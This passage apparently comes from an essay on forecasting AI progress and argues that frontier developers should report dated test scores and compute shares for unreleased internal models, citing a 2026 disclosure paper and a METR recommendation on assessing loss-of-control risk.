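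The best test would be a series of dated scores for each company's strongest internal model, including any it never releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this. Companies would report scores on a few tests relevant to AI research after every major update to an internal model, and at least every 90 days. They would also report what share of their internal computing goes to these models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers share evidence with METR, and covers how to analyse whether automation is speeding up progress inside a company.

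With such scores, forecasters could measure how long a public model took to match each internal one. Release dates would be a good guide to progress if this lag stayed at around two months for every leading company, but if it kept growing, forecasts based on public models would be getting worse.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some disclosures could reveal a company's strategy or make its rivals hurry. Publishing the scores six months late would reduce that risk and still let forecasters work out how long the gap had been.
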